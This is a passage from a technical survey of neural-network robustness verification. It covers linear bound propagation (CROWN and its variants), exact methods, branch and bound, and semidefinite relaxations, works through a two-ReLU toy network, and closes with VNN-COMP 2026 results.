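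In an appendix on other norms, Mao and colleagues explain that they limited their benchmark to l-infinity partly because the exact shape of an l2 ball is hard to track through a linear layer and a ReLU layer. They write that bound propagation therefore has to enclose the ball in a box. At an l2 radius of 1, which is common in work on randomized smoothing, the box around any image contains every valid image, so a bound over it is useless. They add that the deterministic l2 methods they know of have handled only small models, including one with 192 hidden units, while their own standard network has over 10 million parameters.

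The arithmetic about the box is right, but the argument about shape applies equally to the l-infinity ball. As the diamond shows, that ball also stops being a box after one layer, and IBP then encloses it in a new box. The disadvantage specific to the l2 ball comes from the first box, which the dual norm makes unnecessary. Linear bound propagation doesn't track shapes at all.

### Linear bounds, carried backward

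The method replaces each ReLU by two straight lines, one that stays below it and one that stays above it. Suppose that a unit's input z lies between l and u over the ball. If l is at least 0, the ReLU simply returns z, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0, so in both cases it is already linear. The difficult case is an unstable ReLU, where l is negative and u is positive. There

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

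The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, and it is the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on that interval. The lower line allows a choice of slope.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned these lines into an algorithm called CROWN. It starts with the margin written as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, with a coefficient for each unit. To get a lower bound, the program replaces each output as follows:

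- if the coefficient is positive, it puts in the lower line;
- if the coefficient is negative, it puts in the upper line.

The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in the inputs of those ReLUs. Each of these inputs is an affine function of the layer before, so the program multiplies the coefficients by that layer's weight matrix, collects the constants and repeats the replacement one layer further back. When it reaches the input it has weights w and a constant c with

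m(x') ≥ w·x' + c for every x' in the ball.

The dual norm rule then finishes the job:

lowest margin ≥ w·x + c − r·‖w‖_q

with q = 1 for an l-infinity ball and q = 2 for an l2 ball.

This method requires l and u for every hidden unit. CROWN computes them by the same procedure, treating each unit in turn as the output, starting from the first hidden layer. The norm therefore affects only the final step of each backward pass, where r·‖w‖_q is subtracted or added. Changing only q, from 1 to 2, turns an l-infinity verifier into an l2 verifier. The same method works for other activations, given valid linear bounds on them. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use chords and tangents.

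CROWN takes longer to run than IBP. With m layers of n units each, its running time grows as m²n³, because bounding each layer requires separate backward passes through all the earlier ones. Since l and u change with r, the largest certified radius is hard to write as a formula, so CROWN finds it by bisection.

On the toy network both ReLUs enter the margin with coefficient −1, so the program uses the chord for each. Both inputs lie between −u and u, where u is 2r for the l-infinity ball and √2·r for the l2 ball. The chord is then (z + u)/2, and

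g(x) ≥ 2 − (x1 + x2 + u)/2 − (x1 − x2 + u)/2 = 2 − u − x1.

The x2 terms cancel because x2 adds to one unit the same amount it subtracts from the other. IBP discards this information. The remaining weights are −1 and 0, with a norm of 1 for either q, so the final bound is 2 − 3r for the l-infinity ball and 2 − (1 + √2)·r for the l2 ball.

| Method on the toy network | Certified l-infinity radius | Certified l2 radius |
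|---|---|---|
| IBP from a box | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| IBP, dual norm at the first layer | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Linear bounds, hidden units bounded from a box | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Linear bounds throughout (CROWN) | 0.667 | 0.828 |
| True radius | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows why the hidden units' bounds must also use the norm that defines the perturbation. A program that computed l and u from a box enclosing the l2 ball, and used the l2 norm only in the last step, would lose all the improvement that comes from using the ball instead of the box.

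The remaining looseness comes from the chords. At the input (r, 0), where the true margin is lowest, both ReLUs return r. For the l-infinity ball, the chords give 1.5r each, so the bound falls below the true minimum by r. For the l2 ball, u is smaller, so the chords are lower and give about 1.21r each.

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) developed DeepPoly, a closely related system that stores an upper and a lower linear constraint for every unit. Their worked example starts with the same two hidden units, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, for inputs between −1 and 1. DeepPoly gives an upper bound of 3 on the sum of the two ReLUs, compared with 4 from intervals and a true maximum of 2.

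In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify an average l2 radius of 0.075 and an average l-infinity radius of 0.0017 on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 units per layer. This took about 22 and 17 seconds per image, respectively, on one processor thread. These radii hold against a single randomly chosen rival class, so the radius against all nine can be no larger. The results show that linear bound propagation can handle l2 balls on networks with thousands of hidden units, contrary to what the appendix by Mao and colleagues suggests. But the l2 radius is far below the commonly used 0.5, and the l-infinity radius is less than half of one 8-bit step, so the appendix is better supported as a judgement about useful radii on large networks.

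### Choosing the lower slope

The tightest convex region around an unstable ReLU is a triangle, with the chord on top and two edges below, the lines 0 and z. Singh and colleagues keep only one of the lower edges, because keeping both could make the number of constraints explode over many layers. DeepPoly picks the edge that leaves the smaller area between the lines, which is 0 when the interval extends further to the negative side and z when it extends further to the positive side. CROWN has the same rule, except for ties. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the slope of the chord. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the area rule certified radii 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on the CIFAR-10 network. (Papers don't always keep the names apart. Song and colleagues use equal slopes and attribute them to CROWN. Equal slopes have the advantage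 that the upper and lower bounds share one set of coefficients.)

The smallest area does not always give the best bound on the margin. For example, the function ReLU(z) − 0.3z has a minimum of 0 for z between −1 and 1. Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower line αz gives a bound equal to the minimum of (α − 0.3)z, which is −|α − 0.3|. A slope of 0 gives −0.3, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.5 gives −0.2, and the slope of 1 that CROWN's rule selects here gives −0.7. Only a slope of 0.3 gives the exact minimum. The best slope depends on the rest of the network.

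α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as adjustable parameters. It computes how the final bound changes with each slope and raises the bound by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the bound is sound at each step and the program can stop as soon as it exceeds zero. According to the developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the optimisation covers the hidden units' bounds together with the final one. It runs on auto_LiRPA, a library that applies linear bound propagation to general computation graphs on graphics processors, including convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. The first-placed tool in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines these bounds with branch and bound, a way of splitting the problem into cases.

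α-CROWN does not improve the bound on the toy network. Both ReLUs have negative coefficients, so the bound contains no lower lines to adjust, and the chords are already as low as possible. Bounding each unit separately with straight lines therefore cannot certify more than 0.667 and 0.828.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had arrived at nearly the same computation through linear programming duality. Their method, which Zhang and colleagues list among the predecessors of their own, replaces every unstable ReLU with its triangle. Minimising the margin then becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted choice of variables gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter found that this dual has the form of a network that applies the original weights in reverse, so one backward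 pass through the "dual network" yields a certificate without a solver. The dual has one free variable for each unstable ReLU, which serves as the lower slope, and their default choice matches Fast-Lin's. The last term of the dual objective subtracts the radius times the dual norm of the vector that the backward pass produces at the input. On the toy network, the result is the same as CROWN's.

Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds. For ReLU(z) with z between −1 and 1, the linear lower bound z has a minimum of −1, while interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the correct minimum of 0. Since both bounds are valid, a program can compute both and keep the tighter one.

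### Why depth and width make bounds looser

Mao and colleagues note that the error of IBP grows exponentially with depth. A chain of affine layers without activations shows why, and how width affects the growth. Suppose every layer has n units and each weight is 1/√n or −1/√n, with the sign chosen at random, so that typical values neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer.

In the first layer, an l-infinity ball of radius r gives each unit an interval of radius √n·r, which is exact. In the second layer, IBP multiplies by √n again and gets n·r. The true radius is only about 0.8·√n·r, because the two layers together are a single linear function whose weights are sums of n terms with mixed signs that mostly cancel. IBP overstates the radius by a factor of about 1.25·√n, and every further layer multiplies this factor by another √n. With 1,024 units per layer, the factor is about 40 after two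 layers and about 1,280 after three. Trained weights are not random, and networks trained on IBP bounds have much tighter bounds, but on an ordinary deep network IBP usually proves nothing at a useful radius.

Linear bound propagation is exact on this example because it multiplies the matrices with their signs and takes absolute values only once, at the input. Any looseness comes only from unstable ReLUs. The chord lies above the ReLU by at most −u·l/(u − l), which is u/2 for an interval from −u to u, and the margin bound can loosen by that amount times the absolute value of the unit's coefficient. In a wider network, more units can loosen the bound. Depth compounds the effect because a loose bound in one layer widens the intervals in the next, which raises the chords there and makes more units appear unstable.

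Some of those units are actually stable. Mao and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs in CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, both by sampling inputs from the ball, which gives a lower bound on the count, and by IBP, which gives an upper bound. In a network trained for tight bounds with a mixture of attacks and IBP bounds, 1.5% of the units were unstable by sampling and 3.4% by IBP.

Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer. The average certified l-infinity radius fell from 0.026 for a three-layer network to 0.010 for a four-layer one. The two networks were trained separately, and the deeper one may have been easier to fool, so looser bounds may not explain the whole drop.

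### Transformers

Network size alone does not rule out bound propagation. The 2026 competition included VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters. The transformers tested, which use the architecture behind language models and many recent image models, are far smaller. The same competition's vision transformers have two and three layers, with three attention heads each, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with batch normalisation, which is easier to bound. The l-infinity radius is 1/255. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers left out images that a basic CROWN-style method could verify easily, so linear bounds alone can verify some images at this scale.

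Attention is the main obstacle. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying numbers called queries and keys, and both of these depend on the input. A ReLU depends on one number and needs a line above and a line below. A product of two uncertain numbers needs planes. If q is at least q_L and k is at least k_L, then (q − q_L)·(k − k_L) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives the lower plane

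q·k ≥ k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L.

The upper limits q_U and k_U give a second lower plane in the same way. Each plane is exact along two edges of the rectangle of possible values and loose at the opposite corner.

Earlier verifiers always used the same one of the two planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the larger of the two as the first plane plus a ReLU of their difference. Relaxing that ReLU with a lower slope α gives a mixture of the two planes, so α-CROWN's optimisation can also be applied to attention. They tested the method on text classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, letting one word at a time vary within an l1 ball around its numerical representation. At six layers, the optimised bounds certified radii up to 3.6 times those of the older method.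 On one-layer networks the two methods performed about equally, which is consistent with looseness compounding with depth. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage.

The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) identifies this step as the reason transformers remain harder to verify than other networks. General-purpose tools lose precision by relaxing the softmax before combining its outputs. The paper instead computes the exact minimum of any linear combination of softmax outputs, given an interval for each score. Such a combination is a weighted average of fixed coefficients. Raising a score moves the average towards that score's coefficient, so the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval. No sound method that uses only the intervals and coefficients can give a tighter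 bound. But the bound ignores dependencies between the scores, the same kind of information that IBP loses on the toy network.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behaviour of individual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model. At a perturbation size of 0.0005, one head passed in every case and another in only 1.7%, although both appeared to do the same job on unperturbed inputs. At 0.002, the certificates failed for all four heads tested. One layer deeper, CROWN gave worse results than plain IBP because its linear bounds became enormous when propagated backward through the softmax.

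## Exact verification and tighter relaxations

Linear bounds certify the toy network up to a radius of 0.667 in the l-infinity norm and 0.828 in the l2 norm, although the true radius is 1 in both. Adjusting the slopes doesn't increase these radii. To close the gap, a verifier can instead split the ball into cases on which the network is linear and solve each one exactly, or use a relaxation that bounds several ReLUs together.

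### Finitely many linear pieces

Fixing whether each ReLU in a network is on (returns its input) or off (returns zero) makes the network a single linear function. The inputs that produce this pattern are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, one per ReLU. Finding the lowest margin over the piece of an l-infinity ball with a given pattern is a linear program, which standard solvers handle exactly. For an l2 ball, the problem has one extra curved constraint but is still convex. A network with n unstable ReLUs has at most 2^n patterns in the ball, so a program that checks them all always finishes with the right answer. The toy network has four patterns, one for each wedge.

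Checking all 2^n on/off patterns of n ReLUs is infeasible for most networks. ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, consists of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2^300, or about 10^90, on/off combinations per network. Most of these never occur, however. A set of n lines cuts a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, so 50 first-layer ReLUs in a network with two inputs have at most 1,276 patterns. With five inputs the limit is about 2.4 million, while 2^50 is about 10^15. This saving disappears for images, because all 2^n patterns of n first-layer ReLUs can occur when the network has at least n inputs.

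### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a linear property is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is quick to check, and that a fast algorithm for deciding whether one exists would give fast algorithms for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Every known algorithm takes exponential time on some instances.

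Their proof turns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input x_j, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, so its negation is 1 − x_j. If a clause contains the terms q1, q2 and q3, then ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) is 1 when all three are false and 0 when at least one is true.

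Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would allow variables that are neither true nor false. To rule these out, Katz and colleagues add a piece of network that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε, and they require the result to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this condition doesn't exclude all intermediate values, because x = 0.5 gives 0 and passes. Requiring the result to equal ε fixes this, since only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

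With ε = 1/2 the expression is just |x − 1/2|, and the whole construction fits into one margin function. For k variables it is

m(x) = Σ over clauses of ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) + k/2 − Σ over j of |x_j − 1/2|.

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so this is a network with one hidden layer. The l-infinity ball of radius 1/2 around the point (1/2, …, 1/2) is the cube of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. On this cube, m is never negative and equals zero only at a corner that satisfies every clause. A fast algorithm for deciding whether the margin stays positive would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

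The same function shows that exact certification is NP-hard for the l2 norm as well as for l-infinity. Take the l2 ball with the same centre and radius √k/2, so that its surface passes through the corners of the cube. By Hölder's inequality, Σ|x_j − 1/2| is at most √k · √k/2 = k/2 in this ball, with equality only at the corners. So m again reaches zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) strengthens the original theorem by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for one-layer networks and simple properties. The original proof assumed that counterexamples can be written in reasonably few digits, which is necessary for checking them quickly. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves a bound on the number of digits.

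NP-completeness concerns the worst case. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 consists of 100 networks, built from components like those above, that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the tools decided all 100 correctly within the time limit. This shows that verifiers can solve some problems with this structure, but it is weak evidence about the hardest cases, because formulas of that size are also easy for dedicated 3-SAT programs.

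### Handing the network to a solver

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method for linear programs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs one violation at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when it has had to repair the same ReLU repeatedly, so many ReLUs never need splitting. Reluplex proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than any network verified before. Some of these problems took days. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

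A more common approach is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a ReLU has input z and output y, and that z lies between l and u over the ball, with l negative and u positive. One switch variable s, which must be 0 or 1, describes the ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·s

y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

If s is 1, the second and fourth lines give y = z. If s is 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. The rest of the network is already linear. Katz and colleagues used a version with a very large constant M in place of l and u when they compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers.

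Tight values of l and u greatly reduce the running time. A solver starts by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the four lines into the triangle around the ReLU from the previous section, with the chord on top. If the program uses −M and M in place of l and u, the chord becomes (z + M)/2, which is too high to prove anything, and the solver has to try both values of almost every switch. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN tightens l and u with α-CROWN and then passes a mixed-integer program to a commercial solver.

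The choice of norm affects only the description of the ball. An l-infinity ball adds two linear inequalities per input, x_i − r ≤ x'_i ≤ x_i + r, so the whole problem remains a mixed-integer linear program. An l2 ball adds the single constraint

(x'_1 − x_1)² + … + (x'_d − x_d)² ≤ r²,

which is quadratic. This calls for a solver that handles mixed-integer problems with quadratic constraints. Such solvers exist, and the constraint is convex, but they are usually slower. A linear solver can restart cheaply from the solution of the previous subproblem, and much of that advantage is lost once a curved constraint is present. A user can instead ask for the nearest counterexample, which moves the squares into the quantity to be minimised and leaves all the constraints linear. Reluplex in its original form can do neither, since its formulas allow a variable to be multiplied only by a constant.

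### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the case splits of exact search with the fast bounds of CROWN. The program first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero, and bounds each case separately. The chosen ReLU is linear in both cases, so its chord disappears and the bounds usually rise. The program then splits any case whose bound is still not positive. An attack runs alongside, and the search stops as soon as the attack finds a counterexample.

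On the toy network, write a for x1 + x2 and b for x1 − x2, the inputs of the two ReLUs. Splitting on a and then, where necessary, on b gives these lower bounds on the margin:

| Case | l-infinity ball | l2 ball | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | 2 − 3r | 2 − 2.41r | split on a |
| a ≤ 0 | 2 − 2r | 2 − 1.41r | finished |
| a ≥ 0 | 2 − 3r | 2 − 2.29r | split on b |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 2 − 2r | 2 − 1.41r | finished |
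| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | 2 − 2r | 2 − 2r | finished |

All three finished cases have positive bounds for every r below 1, so together they prove the true radius in both norms. A split doesn't always improve the bound immediately. In the l-infinity ball, the bound for the half with a ≥ 0 is no better than the one for the whole ball, and it improves only after the split on b.

None of the cases in this example needs the restriction on the sign of a, because the bound over the whole ball is good enough once the chord is removed. Usually the restriction matters. One example is the function ReLU(z) − 0.5z for z between −1 and 1. In the case z ≤ 0, the ReLU is zero, so the function equals −0.5z and its minimum is 0. Minimising −0.5z over the whole interval, without the restriction z ≤ 0, gives −0.5.

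For a single variable, the program could shorten the interval, but for a ReLU deep in a network, z depends on all the inputs, and the restriction cuts the ball along a complicated surface. β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, handles the restriction by adding a multiple of z to the function. When z ≤ 0, the term β·z is never positive for β ≥ 0, so adding it never raises the function, and any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the original. With β = 0.5, the sum is 0 for every z, which gives the exact minimum. When z ≥ 0, the program subtracts β·z instead.

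Each split adds one such multiplier, and the program adjusts all of them by gradient ascent together with the slopes of α-CROWN. The extra terms only change the coefficients that the backward pass carries to the input, so the program still ends with a linear function over a complete norm ball and subtracts r times the dual norm as before. Branch and bound with β-CROWN therefore works for an l2 ball without a quadratic solver. Because the bounds are matrix operations, a graphics processor can compute them for thousands of cases at once.

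Some tools split the input region instead of the ReLUs. This works well with few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and poorly with 3,072 inputs. It also suits l-infinity balls better than l2 balls, because half of a box is still a box, but half of an l2 ball is not a ball.

The number of cases can double with every split, so the number of unstable ReLUs matters more than the total number in the network. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark tests this with networks rewritten to compute the same function but have more unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, solved 52.

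### Growing a ball through the linear regions

Geometric methods search for the exact radius directly. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, which starts in the linear piece that contains the image and works outwards. It keeps a list of the walls of every piece it has visited, ordered by distance from the image, and takes the nearest wall from the list at each step. If that wall separates two linear pieces, GeoCert crosses it and adds the new piece's walls to the list. The search ends when the nearest wall is part of the decision boundary, and the distance to that wall is the exact radius.

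GeoCert in effect inflates a ball and processes each wall as the ball reaches it. The distance to the latest wall is always a valid certified radius, so a user who stops the program early still gets a certificate. The one-piece formula of Croce and Hein certifies nothing at the origin of the toy network, but GeoCert crosses the walls at distance 0 and continues to the decision boundary at distance 1.

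GeoCert uses the norm only to compute the distance to a wall, which means solving a linear program for l-infinity and a quadratic program with linear constraints for l2. It accepts any lp norm with p at least 1, because each gives a convex problem. It is one of the few exact methods that handle l-infinity and l2 balls the same way.

*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, which uses the order of the network's layers. The first layer's ReLUs divide the input space along hyperplanes, and the second layer's ReLUs divide each resulting region further. LayerCert explores the coarse regions first and divides a region only when the growing ball around the input reaches it. It can also discard a region if a quickly computed relaxation shows that the decision boundary doesn't pass through it. Lim and colleagues proved that, under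 certain conditions, LayerCert solves fewer and smaller convex problems than GeoCert.

Both teams tested their methods mainly on small, fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits, with layers of tens of units. In much larger networks, a ball big enough to be useful contains too many linear pieces for these methods to handle. Branch and bound has the same worst case, but one good bound can settle a case that contains millions of pieces, whereas GeoCert has to visit each piece that the ball enters.

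### The limit of bounding one unit at a time

Tighter initial bounds would reduce the need for case splitting. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that CROWN, the dual network of Wong and Kolter, and many similar methods all approximate the same convex problem, in which a triangle replaces each unstable ReLU. No method in this family can prove a better bound than the exact solution of that problem. They computed this solution for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using more than 22 years of processor time, but it closed little of the gap between the bounds that fast methods had already proved and the perturbations that attacks had found.

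The toy network shows where the barrier comes from. Write y1 and y2 for the outputs of its two ReLUs. Since ReLU(z) is (z + |z|)/2, their sum is exactly

y1 + y2 = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|).

Both balls limit the last term to r, so y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + r. Adding the two chords gives looser limits of x1 + 2r for the l-infinity ball and x1 + 1.41r for the l2 ball. The joint limit is lower because it accounts for how the two ReLUs vary together, which no constraint on a single ReLU can do.

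Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities that involve several ReLUs. With y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + r, the margin is at least 2 − x1 − r, which is at least 2 − 2r, so this one inequality is enough to certify the true radius in both norms without splitting. Singh and colleagues built a verifier called kPoly on this idea in 2019. It takes small groups of ReLUs in the same layer, bounds combinations of their inputs such as sums and differences, and computes the tightest convex region around the group's possible inputs and outputs. The computation required rises steeply with group size, so the groups usually contain only a few units, and the verifier has to choose which units to group.

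Current tools combine this idea with branch and bound. GCP-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, adds inequalities that involve several ReLUs to the backward pass and gives each inequality its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. These inequalities are called cutting planes because they cut impossible combinations off the relaxed region. Another component, BICCOS, derives them from the cases that branch and bound has already ruled out. If the search shows that three particular ReLUs can't all be on when the margin is negative, the program can use that fact in every other case.

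### Semidefinite relaxations and the l2 ball

A ReLU with input z and output y also satisfies three conditions that involve no cases at all:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0.

The last one is quadratic. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) turned these conditions into a verifier in *Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*. They list all the inputs and ReLU outputs in one long vector, together with the number 1, and form the matrix of all products of pairs of entries. Every quadratic condition on the vector is a linear condition on this matrix. A matrix of products has rank one, which is hard to enforce, so the relaxation only requires it to be positive semidefinite (no negative eigenvalues). The result is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle. Because the matrix has an entry for every pair of units, the relaxation accounts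 for how units vary together.

An l2 ball fits this framework without loss. Its one constraint, that the squared changes add up to at most r², is a limit on the sum of some diagonal entries of the matrix. The toy network shows the benefit. Completing the square in y·(y − z) = 0 gives (y − z/2)² = z²/4. Adding this up over the two ReLUs, whose inputs are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, gives

(y1 − (x1 + x2)/2)² + (y2 − (x1 − x2)/2)² = (x1² + x2²)/2 ≤ r²/2.

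If the squares of two numbers add up to at most r²/2, the numbers add up to at most r. So y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + r, which is the joint inequality from above. It follows from conditions that the relaxation already contains, so it doesn't require choosing a group of units or computing a convex region.

For the l-infinity ball, the relaxation includes x1² ≤ r² and x2² ≤ r² as separate conditions. This raises the right-hand side above to r², and the limit on y1 + y2 becomes x1 + 1.41r. The basic relaxation cannot give a tighter limit here because it represents the square only through squared values and averages.

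| Method on the toy network | Certified l-infinity radius | Certified l2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Best relaxation of each ReLU alone | 0.667 | 0.828 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.828 | 1 |
| One inequality for both ReLUs | 1 | 1 |
| Branch and bound, three cases | 1 | 1 |

Semidefinite programs are difficult to use because of their size. An MNIST network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs needs a matrix with 1,285 rows and columns, or about 1.65 million entries, and the running time of standard solvers grows at least as the cube of the number of rows. Maleki and colleagues used a network of this size in the l-infinity experiment described earlier. The semidefinite solver took 156 minutes for the full set of inputs. Running the linear relaxation first, which certified 14% of them, cut the total to 72 minutes. For one image of an 8, a loose semidefinite relaxation could not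 rule out that the network would classify it as a 2, since the worst-case difference between the 2 score and the 8 score was 0.04. Adding more constraints lowered the difference to −0.18 and certified the image.

SDP-CROWN, which Chiu, Chen and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the large matrix. It applies the completed-square argument above to a whole layer at once and turns the result into a linear bound that CROWN can use in its backward pass. This adds one adjustable number per layer. The bound can be tighter than separate bounds on the n units of a layer by a factor of up to √n, the same factor that separates an l2 ball from the box around it. Chiu and colleagues ran the method on networks with up to 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters, which are far too large for a full semidefinite solver. For l2 certificates on ordinary ReLU networks, this looks like the most promising relaxation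 in this section, because it tightens linear bounds on round sets, where they are weak, and needs about as much computation.

Semidefinite bounds can also cover regions much larger than a small ball around one image. In *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (2024), Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained a classifier on an artificial problem called Adversarial Spheres, where the two classes are the points on two concentric spheres. They proved that the network classifies every point of one class correctly in up to 40 input dimensions. Such a certificate needs no test inputs. But a CIFAR-10 image has about 80 times as many dimensions, and there is no formula a verifier could use to describe the classes of real photographs.

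### What the tools can solve in 2026

VNN-COMP is the best source of comparable figures, since the organisers run all the tools themselves on machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT as the top three of seven ranked tools. The 2026 ranking had 13 tools from 11 teams.

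The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
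| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wrote most of it. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques described so far, including mixed-integer programs, adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The new entrant came within 3% of α,β-CROWN, which a large academic group has developed over many years. In the main track, Vibecheck received no penalties for wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN received one.

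SuperSimple's row shows roughly how much case splitting adds. Its attack found about 85% as many counterexamples as the winner did, but its bounds proved only 27% as many properties. Part of that difference may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Four benchmarks test l-infinity robustness of image classifiers that are hard for current tools. Each cell below gives the number of properties proved, followed by the number of counterexamples found:

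| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 104 + 33 | 88 + 31 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 100 + 36 | 75 + 35 |
| Vision transformers, radius 1/255 | 200 | 123 + 0 | 111 + 0 | 63 + 0 | 70 + 0 |
| Certified-training networks | 60 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 16 + 4 | 6 + 10 |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 100 and 200 classes, respectively. The networks for them have 17 to 19 convolutional layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, so exact methods now work on networks of this size. To keep the problems difficult, the designers removed images that plain CROWN could verify and most of those that an attack could break, so the shares solved are not certified accuracies. SuperSimple proved none of the properties in these two benchmarks.

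The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but the competition offers no way to tell whether they are correct. The benchmark's designers had filtered out instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

Exact verification still leaves some cases undecided, even on networks trained to be easy to certify. The certified-training benchmark uses six such networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. To prepare the benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% for the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 to 14.3% for a wide network at 2/255. The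 benchmark was built to include many of the slow cases, with an average time limit of six minutes, and the winner solved 38 of 60. Undecided images count as uncertified, so the wide network's published certified accuracy of 60% could be up to 14 points too low.

### The missing l2 benchmarks

All these robustness results concern boxes. VNN-LIB 1.0, the specification language of earlier competitions, could express only linear conditions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a subset of linear real arithmetic. It could not express an l2 ball, which is quadratic. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track also has a 1.0 version, so none of them uses an l2 ball. In the smaller extended track, only four benchmarks have no 1.0 version. Two of these compare copies or variants of the ACAS Xu networks, and the other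 two concern cruise control and a network with several kinds of input.

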